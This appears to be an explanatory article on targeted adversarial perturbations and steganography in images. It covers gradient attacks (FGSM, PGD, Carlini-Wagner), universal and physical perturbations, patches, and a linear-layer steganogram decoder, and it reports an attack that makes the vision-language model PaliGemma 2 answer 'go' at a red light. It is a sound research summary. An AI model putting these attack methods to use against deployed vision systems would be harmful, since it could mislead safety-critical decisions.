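# Targeted adversarial perturbations and hidden data in images

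## Neural networks, small changes to images, and hidden messages: the basics

A targeted adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a neural network gives an output that someone chose in advance. The picture usually looks the same to a person. Steganography is the much older practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, and digital photographs are a popular place to hide one. Both techniques can involve changing an image too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that a machine can pick up.

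The best-known early example of targeted perturbations comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern to each. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich". One of the originals, reproduced in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), shows a dog. The researchers chose their photographs at random and did not select among them afterwards. They magnified the added patterns ten times to make them visible in print.

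For hidden messages there is a spy case. In 2018 the US government charged Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, with stealing trade secrets about turbines. The Department of Justice's *New York Man Charged With Theft of Trade Secrets* sets out the allegation that Zheng hid company files in a digital picture of a sunset. Schneier on Security's *Real-World Steganography* (2023), which quotes an article written after Zheng's conviction, adds that he mailed the picture to himself. (An image file also has sections that viewers ignore, and data can go there without touching the picture at all. The methods that resemble adversarial perturbations change the pixels.)

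### An image as an array, a network as a function

A colour photograph on a computer is an array of whole numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each number takes one of 256 levels, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the screen can show). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, therefore has 150,528 numbers. Programs usually divide these numbers by 255, so they range from 0 to 1 and adjacent levels differ by 1/255.

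A classifier is a function that takes this array and returns a list of scores, one for each possible label. To compute the scores, the network multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear operation, and repeats these steps over many layers. A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the answer.

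Training sets the network's weights by reducing the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. For most classifiers, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives that label a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives it 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of images.

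The same calculation can be done for the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is an array of the same shape as the image, with one slope for each colour value. It is written ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y the label. If the slope at a pixel's green value is −0.4, raising that value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the same procedure that makes training feasible, computes this gradient efficiently. An attacker who sets y to "ostrich" can use the gradient to find which colour values to raise and which to lower to make "ostrich" more probable.

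### How large is a small change?

Write x for the original image and x + δ for the altered one. The perturbation δ is then an array of differences, one for each colour value, and researchers usually sum up its size in one of two ways:

- The L∞ norm is the largest single difference: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension per colour value: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

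The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size allowed for a perturbation. A common budget for colour photographs is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 of the 256 levels, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 150,528 values by up to this amount at once.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L∞ norm of 1, the maximum, but an L2 norm of only about 1.7. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 8 levels gives an L∞ norm of only 0.03 but an L2 norm of about 12. A sensible limit on the size of changes also depends on the images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel is roughly either ink or blank, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25, about 64 levels, and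 people could still read the digits. For a photograph, they used a change equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Rotating a photograph very slightly changes a great many colour values, so the distance is large even though hardly anyone will notice the rotation. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives this example and also the reverse case, where removing a few important edges makes an obvious difference but a small distance. The norms are popular more because they are convenient than because evidence supports them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used norms of this family in their attacks. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other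 papers did, and the rest gave no reason. After its own experiments with people, the paper warned against all the measures it tested, including more elaborate ones such as structural similarity, which compares local patterns instead of single pixels.

In this literature, "imperceptible" often means little more than "within the perturbation budget". A change that people would dismiss can still have some effect on them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an influence on human observers as well as on networks.

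### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, defines the terms this way. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen one. Targeted attacks are harder because, with a thousand possible labels, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of 999 and a targeted attacker with only one. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which kind of attack produced it. In a widely used teaching example from Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier gives a photograph 91% for "pig" and, after a faint layer of noise is added, 99% for "airliner". The attacker could have chosen "airliner" or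 accepted any label other than "pig".

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access but may be able to send images to the model and see its outputs. Such an attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which is open to inspection, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model. White-box access is a strong assumption for a real attacker. The main reason to study it anyway, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is that it tests a system against the worst case.

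The methods above change only the picture given to the network, not the network itself. Data poisoning instead changes the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In clean-label poisoning, every altered picture keeps a label that looks correct to a person checking the data by eye. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. To use a backdoor, the attacker must put the trigger into the training data and later into the picture meant to set off the behaviour.

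### Hiding a message in the lowest bits

In steganography, the cover image is the original picture, the secret is the data to be hidden, and the stego image is the picture that carries the secret. A decoder, which may be a simple rule or a trained network, extracts the secret. Encryption makes a message unreadable rather than hiding it, and an unreadable message can itself raise suspicion.

The simplest method uses the least significant bit. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and the last of them only decides whether the value is even or odd. Let even stand for 0 and odd for 1. To hide the letter A, which in the standard ASCII code is 01000001, take eight colour values from the cover image, say

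200, 131, 90, 54, 77, 120, 15, 240

and adjust each one, where necessary, until its last digit matches the corresponding bit of the letter:

200, 131, 90, 54, **76**, 120, **14**, **241**

Three values have changed, each by one level. The decoder goes through the picture and notes whether each value is even or odd.

The amount of data hidden in a picture is measured in bits per pixel, the number of hidden bits divided by the number of pixels. The method reaches 3 bits per pixel by hiding one bit in each of a pixel's three colour values. A 224-by-224 picture can then hold 18,816 characters, or roughly three thousand words of English, with no colour value changed by more than 1/255. This maximum change, which the L∞ norm measures, is an eighth of the usual limit for adversarial perturbations.

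For distortion, people who work on hidden data mostly quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. With colour values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures. A higher figure means less distortion. If the hidden bits are as good as random, filling every lowest bit changes about half of the values by one level, which gives 51 dB. Moving every value by 8 levels gives 30 dB. The ostrich pictures fall between the two: Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.006508 on the scale from 0 to 1, and if that is a root-mean-square figure, as it is in their experiments with digits, it amounts to 1.7 levels, or about 44 dB.

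For images of a given size, PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale, so it is no better a guide to what people see. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) measured PSNR for attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs. A standard attack had a PSNR of 31.3 dB with an L∞ budget and 40.9 dB with an L2 budget. For images of that size, 40.9 dB corresponds to an L2 norm of 0.5.

Hidden data must escape both the eye and steganalysis, which detects it using statistics or a trained network. Least-significant-bit hiding is poor at evading steganalysis. The lowest bits of a real photograph look like noise but are not perfectly random, whereas an encrypted message very nearly is. A region whose lowest bits are too random compared with the next-lowest bits of the same pixels therefore reveals that a message is present.

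In this scheme the sender and receiver agree on the decoder beforehand, whereas the attacker in the ostrich example worked with AlexNet's existing weights. Early on, Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as a sort of "accidental steganography". Some schemes fall between an agreed decoder and an attack on an existing network. Two networks can learn a hiding scheme together, and CycleGAN, an image translator, learned one that nobody had designed.

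### The 2013 discovery

Steganography got its name in 1499 from the title of a treatise disguised as a book of magic. Adversarial perturbations are more recent. In 2004 researchers showed that small changes to an e-mail could get it past the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio's group and Szegedy's group independently used gradients to compute such changes, and Szegedy's group did so for deep networks that classify images.

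The result was surprising because hardly anyone had thought to test the assumption that a picture very close to a correctly classified one should get the same label, since a tiny change does not turn a dog into a bird. The assumption holds up fairly well for random changes. When the researchers covered handwritten digits in random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, people could barely read them, but the classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%.

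The perturbations also worked on networks other than the ones they were computed for, though much less reliably. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a smaller one, with two layers of 100, in 20% of cases, while digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one in 7%. Somewhat stronger random noise fooled neither network.

Szegedy and colleagues called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". The term has since spread to any input that someone designs to make a model fail, visible or not, as Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, observe. The original problem was narrower, and it was a targeted one. Given an image x with colour values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a chosen label l, find the perturbation δ that

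- makes ‖δ‖₂ as small as possible,
- subject to f(x + δ) = l,
- with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 1.

The goal is to find the nearest picture that the classifier labels l. Solving this exactly is hard in general, but an approximation was enough for the ostrich examples.

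## Computing a change that produces a chosen output

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest picture with a chosen label. Most later methods fix the size of the change beforehand and bring the network as close to the target as that size permits:

- minimise J(θ, x + δ, t) over δ,
- subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,
- with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here t is the target label, and J is the usual loss, computed for t instead of the true label. Searching for the nearest image that the model labels t shows how small a change is enough, while a fixed limit on the change makes it easy to compare attacks at equal strength. Both approaches need gradients, and the methods below assume white-box access.

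### Trading size against loss

A label is all or nothing. As the colour values change, the answer stays "dog" until it suddenly becomes "ostrich", so the condition f(x + δ) = t gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

c · ‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, t)

while keeping every colour value in range. The constant c is the price of distortion. If it is too high, δ stays near zero and the label doesn't change. If it is too low, the label changes but the picture suffers more than it has to. So the researchers ran the whole optimisation with several values of c, looking for the closest picture that got the target label. For the optimisation itself they used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. With a convex (bowl-shaped) loss this procedure would find the exact answer. The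 loss of a neural network isn't convex, and the result is an approximation.

The algorithm soon fell out of favour because it was slow, but the formulation lasted. Its main advantage, as the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out, is that an attacker who wants the perturbation to meet a further requirement can add a term to the formula.

### One signed step

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the cost to a single gradient computation. In its targeted form, their fast gradient sign method sets

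δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

Each colour value moves by the full budget, down if raising it would increase the target's loss and up if raising it would reduce the loss. The size of the slope doesn't matter, only its sign. (The original version was untargeted. It has a plus sign and uses the true label.)

A small example shows where the signs come from. Take a classifier with only four inputs, which computes the score of each label as a weighted sum of them. The target's score trails the current label's score by 0.4. Subtracting the current label's weights from the target's weights gives

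(2, −1, 3, −2).

Raising the first input by 0.01 therefore improves the target's position by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 worsens it by 0.01. If no input may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move all four by ε, each in the direction that helps the target: (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε). The target gains 2ε + ε + 3ε + 2ε = 8ε, so it overtakes the current label once ε exceeds 0.4/8 = 0.05. In an 8-bit image, this requires changing each input by at least 13 levels.

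The smallest change by the L2 norm moves each input in proportion to its weight, by (0.044, −0.022, 0.067, −0.044), and its length is 0.4/√18, or about 0.094. The signed step is slightly longer, 0.1, but its largest single change is 0.05 rather than 0.067. The smallest L2 change is the perpendicular from the picture to the boundary between the two labels. *DeepFool* (2015) used this perpendicular in an untargeted attack on deep networks. It approximates the network by a linear one, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats, then stretches the total change slightly so that the picture crosses the boundary.

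For a linear classifier with two labels, no change within the budget does more damage than the signed step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. A signed step of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear around a given picture, so the slope at the starting point can be a poor guide for a long step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) on Inception v3, a Google classifier with a thousand labels. An untargeted signed step of 2 levels halved its accuracy. Larger steps lowered accuracy almost no further until they reached 32 levels, and by 128 levels the noise was hiding the subject from people too.

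### Many small steps inside a budget

The obvious remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one level per step and clipped the picture after every step to keep it within the budget. At ε = 8 they took ten steps. They also used the method to push the network towards the label to which it gave the lowest probability for the original picture. They chose this target because an untargeted attack on a network with a thousand labels often produces uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another.

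Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version of this the standard test. The method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and its targeted form is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, t)) ).

The step size α is a fraction of the budget. Π is the projection, which replaces a picture outside the limits with the nearest one inside them. With an L∞ budget, the projection clips any colour value that overshoots its limit back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and 7 steps of 2 levels, or 20 steps for a harder test. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can reach the edge of the permitted region and continue along it.

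PGD starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original picture. Different starts lead to different endpoints, so an attacker can try many and keep the best. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts for each of five pictures. The endpoints lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would find much better solutions.

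### A loss built on the margin

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the search for the nearest picture and changed the penalty. They traced the weakness of earlier penalties to their uneven slopes. The target label's probability usually starts close to 0, barely changes at first, and then rises sharply near the boundary. In their measurements, the average slope of the penalty was 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest successful one. If the constant weighting the penalty was large enough to start the search, it was about a million times too large by the end, so the search moved toward the target label without keeping distortion small.

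The raw scores, which the network computes just before it turns them into probabilities, change almost in a straight line between the original picture and the altered one. So Carlini and Wagner minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ ),

where Zᵢ is the raw score of label i. The inner difference is the lead of the target's strongest rival. In the example with four inputs it starts at 0.4 and reaches zero when the target draws level. With κ = 0 the penalty then stops falling, and all further effort goes into shrinking δ. The number κ is the confidence parameter: with κ = 0.4, the search continues to gain until the target leads by 0.4, which in the example would take a signed step of 0.1 instead of 0.05. Attackers use high values of κ for perturbations that must also work on another network.

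Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties on handwritten digits with random targets. The usual loss needed changes about a quarter larger than the margin did. Three other details made the method work well:

- To keep colour values in range without clipping, they wrote the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can be any number. Clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
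- They looked for the smallest c that works with 20 rounds of binary search, each with up to 10,000 steps.
- Rounding to whole levels can undo a very small perturbation. When it did, they adjusted single colour values until the target label came back.

The search was ten to a hundred times slower than most earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but it took no more than a few minutes per image.

Optimizing a margin also works on newer models. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was whether to stop or go. The attack used PGD to raise the score of the word "go" relative to "stop". "Go" had the higher score by the eighth step, and by the twentieth it scored 13.7 against 5.6 for "stop". The attack used only methods available in 2017,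 though this result covers one photograph and a model with public weights.

### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

An untargeted attacker can cross the nearest boundary. Suppose another label in the small example trails by only 0.1 and gains just as quickly as the target. A signed step just above 0.0125 would then produce that label, a quarter of the step the chosen target needs. The targeted attacker needs a larger change, and that change must also put the target's score above every other label's. For example, a change that raises the score of "ostrich" may raise the score of "goose" faster.

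Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison on Inception v3 shows how much this matters. They used 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
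| Repeated signed steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ version | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

If the attacker accepts any error, the three methods are equally good, and a change of about one level is enough. With a random target, the single step nearly always fails. Carlini and Wagner tried a range of step sizes for each picture, so a failure means that no step size produced the target. If a third label becomes the top prediction along the way, repeated steps can correct for it because the new gradient also lowers that label's score, whereas a single step cannot change direction.

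Their L2 attack also succeeded every time, but it had to change the image three times as much to produce a randomly chosen label as an untargeted attack did, and seven times as much to produce the least likely label.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack proves that a change of a certain size is enough, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. The best-known example involves defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network with all raw scores divided by a constant, such as 100, before they become probabilities. It then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, using the same division, which is removed in normal use.

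As a result, the second network's raw scores are around a hundred times larger than usual. Its probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then leaves the image unchanged, even though very similar images would fool the network. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the raw scores, reached its target every time. With random targets on handwritten digits, the average L2 change rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. In a shorter 2016 paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner repaired an existing attack, mainly by scaling the scores back down, and it reached its target 96.4% of the time. The same scaling did not fix the one-step method, and they could not explain why.

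Researchers call this problem gradient masking. It can also occur in a network with no defence, because when confidence is very high, the probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input. Tanay and colleagues guarded against it by rescaling their networks' scores until the typical confidence was 95%.

A weak attack can mislead in the same way. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand perturbations of up to 8 levels. It classified 56.1% of pictures correctly after one signed step, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. They also found that networks trained only against one-step perturbations can have no resistance to PGD when the budget is large. They noticed that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had earlier reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, which is impossible because a budget of more than 0.5 is enough to turn any picture plain grey.

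Settling this would require a proof covering every permitted change. Tanay and colleagues note that computing the provably smallest perturbation is infeasible for most models.

### One perturbation for many images

The methods above compute a new change for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that looks for a single δ to change the labels of most pictures. The algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a collection of photographs. If adding δ to a photograph leaves its label unchanged, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would flip the label, adds it to δ, and clips the sum to keep it within the budget. It makes several passes through the collection, until δ changes the labels of a large enough share of the photographs.

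In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 photographs, with a limit of 10 levels, for six networks of the period, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The perturbations were hard to see. When added to 50,000 photographs that had not been used to compute them, they changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the thousand labels, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs.

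The attack is untargeted, but the wrong answers weren't spread evenly. Most photographs ended up with one of a few dominant labels, which the algorithm had found without anyone choosing them. An attacker who wants a particular label can instead minimise the average loss for that label over the collection:

(1/m) · Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ + δ, t), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Training a network on perturbed pictures helped only a little. When the researchers computed a new perturbation for the retrained network, it still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. The later *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computes a universal perturbation from the target network alone, without photographs.

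### Through a printer and a camera

A perturbation that depends on exact colour values might not survive being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered pictures on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone, cropping the photos automatically and classifying them with Inception v3. The network still misclassified a large fraction, although the researchers had not adapted the perturbations for the camera. Conditions were favourable, with normal indoor light and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Other researchers soon found that changing the angle or distance often restored the correct label, which suggested that real systems might be fairly safe.

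Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by putting the camera into the objective. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for an altered picture x′ that maximises

E[ log P(t | T(x′)) − λ · d(T(x′), T(x)) ],

where T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise. P is the network's probability for the target, d measures the visible difference between the two transformed pictures, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. No one can compute the average E exactly. At each step the program draws a few transformations at random, computes the gradient through each and averages the results.

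For solid objects, T stands for a whole process of rendering: the program wraps a colour pattern around a 3D model and draws it from a random viewpoint under random light. For objects that they meant to print, the researchers also included camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printing. All the targets were random:

- Flat pictures, transformed on a computer: 1,000 photographs got the target label in 96.4% of random views on average.
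- Simulated objects: 200 combinations of object and target averaged 83.4%, with some doing much worse.
- A 3D-printed turtle with "rifle" as its target: "rifle" in 82 of 100 photos, another wrong label in 16, and "turtle" in 2.
- A 3D-printed baseball with "espresso" as its target: "espresso" in 59 photos, another wrong label in 31, and the right one in 10.

These results are also for Inception v3, and the two printed objects are a very small sample. Robustness to a wider range of transformations required a larger perturbation, and solid objects needed larger perturbations than flat pictures.

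*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing test with budgets of 2 to 16 levels and a newer phone. This time, printing destroyed the ordinary one-step and PGD perturbations, and the network classified the photos correctly. Part of the difficulty is that some printer and camera distortions have no usable gradient. The paper therefore applies the real distortion when computing the network's answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. With this change, accuracy on the photos fell to zero in many settings. The same pictures worked poorly as attacks when used as digital files, because the search had optimised them for the camera.

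### Patches

An attacker who doesn't mind people seeing the change can drop the limit on its size and restrict its area instead. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a sticker that works in any scene. They averaged over random photographs, as a targeted universal perturbation does, and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch:

maximise over p: E[ log P(t | A(p, x, place, transformation)) ],

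where A pastes the patch p into photograph x. To make the patch less dependent on one network, they optimised it on five classifiers at once.

In their demonstration, VGG16, one of the five classifiers, labeled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier's answer was "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also pasted patches of various sizes into random photographs, 400 for each size, and the computed patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack works because a classifier that must give each picture one label has to pick out the most striking object, and the patch is more striking to it than any real object. The sticker also had some effect on an independent phone app, but only when it filled much of the view.

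Later researchers made patches less conspicuous and put them to more uses. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes patches that look like QR codes, and one that needs no training data but performed no better than the original. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which proposes a defence, lists patch attacks on systems that locate objects or label every region of a picture. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) uses Brown and colleagues' method to provide ready-made patches for testing classifiers that were not used to make them.

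Attacks on newer models still need to account for how a camera will capture the image. NVIDIA researchers also put a patch into the traffic-light picture, changing only the pixels inside a white square. The patch was so sensitive to position and lighting that they thought it unlikely to work as a real sticker. They recommend optimising over random movements and changes in brightness, as Athalye and colleagues did.

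## Why a change too small to see can decide the output

Following the gradient finds a perturbation that works, but it doesn't explain why a network reacts so strongly to a change people don't notice. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2014, and more than one may be right.

### Many small effects add up

Suppose that a linear classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 picture by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and that the total is the lead of one label over another. A signed step of a single level can raise the total by

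150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

With two labels, this takes the favoured one from a probability of 1% to 79%. If each value moves by one level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015,

which leaves the probability at about 1%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's output. If the classifier has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign adds εmn to the weighted sum. The total therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no single value changes by more than ε. They called this "accidental steganography" because a linear classifier responds only to the signal that aligns with its weights, even when the image contains other signals that are far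 stronger.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same reasoning applies to deep networks because they consist largely of parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes them easy to train. When they moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the signed gradient, the raw scores for the ten digits changed piecewise linearly, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of step sizes. This was evidence against an earlier guess by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in tiny, rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images.

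An average of twelve networks trained from different random starts still misread 91.1% of the digits altered to fool it, even though averaging should cancel out the quirks of any one network. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread a digit altered to fool the deep one, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a much less linear kind of network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. It misread 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 97.6% for a standard deep network. Such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers had trouble training deep versions.

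Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of an unaltered picture also grows with the number of pixels, so extra pixels don't increase the perturbation's effect relative to that score. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to about 40 levels per pixel, so having fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

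Tanay and Griffin also created two classes of pictures that have no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift the right half past grey, at which point a person would change the label too.

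How closely the weights match the picture explains the disagreement. To bring a linear score w·x to zero, the signed step must change each value by |w·x| divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly gives a small score relative to the weights as the condition for a small perturbation. In the example with 150,528 values, the weights' absolute values add up to 1,505. Suppose black is −0.5, white is 0.5, and every value is at one extreme or the other. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the score is typically about 1.9, and changing each value by a third of a level cancels it. If every sign matches, the score is 753, and each value has to move by half the full range. High dimension therefore makes a classifier fragile only if the classifier also puts a lot of weight on patterns that are nearly absent from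 the pictures.

### Directions in which pictures hardly vary

Pixel values in real pictures don't vary freely. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and in MNIST the corners are always blank. Real pictures therefore vary widely along some directions in the space of images and hardly at all along others. A classifier's boundary can separate the classes well within the thin region these pictures occupy and still run close alongside it, so a small step out of the region crosses the boundary. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting.

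The effect is easy to derive for a classifier that decides by the sign of w·x. Let u be a direction of length 1 along which natural pictures don't vary at all. After subtracting the average picture, u·x = 0 for each of them. Now add k times u to the weights:

w′ = w + ku.

For every natural picture,

w′·x = w·x + k(u·x) = w·x,

so every score stays the same, and so does the accuracy. But the distance from a picture to the boundary is

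|w′·x| / ‖w′‖ = |w·x| / ‖w + ku‖,

which shrinks towards zero as k grows. If w has length 1, u is at right angles to it and the score is 1, the distance is 1 for k = 0, about 0.1 for k = 10 and about 0.01 for k = 100.

Tanay and colleagues tried this in 2018 on a classifier that tells 3s from 7s, using the direction in which the training digits vary least. Five versions with k between 0 and 100 all had an error rate of 2.0%, but the perturbation needed to fool them became fainter as k increased.

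They then used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where they could not count on a perfectly flat direction. They changed only the first layer of a four-layer network, so that 32 directions of very low variation fed strongly into the features that vary most. Accuracy on test photographs was 92.0% before and after the change, but the median L2 norm of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, each value changes by about a third of a level, down from about seven levels.

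A network can therefore be both accurate and extremely fragile, though here the researchers had added the fragility by hand. Tanay and Griffin's earlier experiments are better evidence that ordinary training can also produce fragile classifiers. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, with a penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the classifier did little more than compare a digit with the average 3 and the average 7, and it was hard to fool. When the penalty was weak, the classifier tilted to fit the training digits too closely, which made it much easier to fool. Convolutional networks are awkward to tilt by hand because their first layers process small patches of the picture, so Tanay and colleagues poisoned the training data to give them a similar weakness.

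### A layer that turns one picture into another

Tanay and colleagues also took the phrase "accidental steganography" literally and used tilting to hide pictures. Their "steganogram decoder" is a single linear layer that leaves ordinary pictures almost unchanged but turns a slightly altered picture into a completely different one, chosen in advance. They built it for CIFAR-10, whose pictures also have 3,072 colour values.

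1. *Sort the directions.* Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rewrites each picture as 3,072 new coordinates, ordered by how much they vary across the training pictures. The first few capture most of what people see. The last ones belong to faint patterns that natural pictures barely contain.
2. *Build the layer.* Start with a layer that outputs its input unchanged. Then add a large multiple of the last coordinate to the first, a large multiple of the second-to-last to the second, and so on for d pairs. The output is yⱼ = xⱼ + Kⱼzⱼ, where xⱼ is the j-th coordinate from the start and zⱼ the j-th from the end.
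3. *Hide the secret.* Take a cover image with coordinates xⱼ and a secret picture with coordinates tⱼ. Leave the cover image alone except for its last d coordinates, and set these to zⱼ = (tⱼ − xⱼ)/Kⱼ. Converting the coordinates back into colour values gives the stego image.
4. *Decode.* The layer computes yⱼ = xⱼ + Kⱼ(tⱼ − xⱼ)/Kⱼ = tⱼ, so the first d coordinates are now those of the secret picture.

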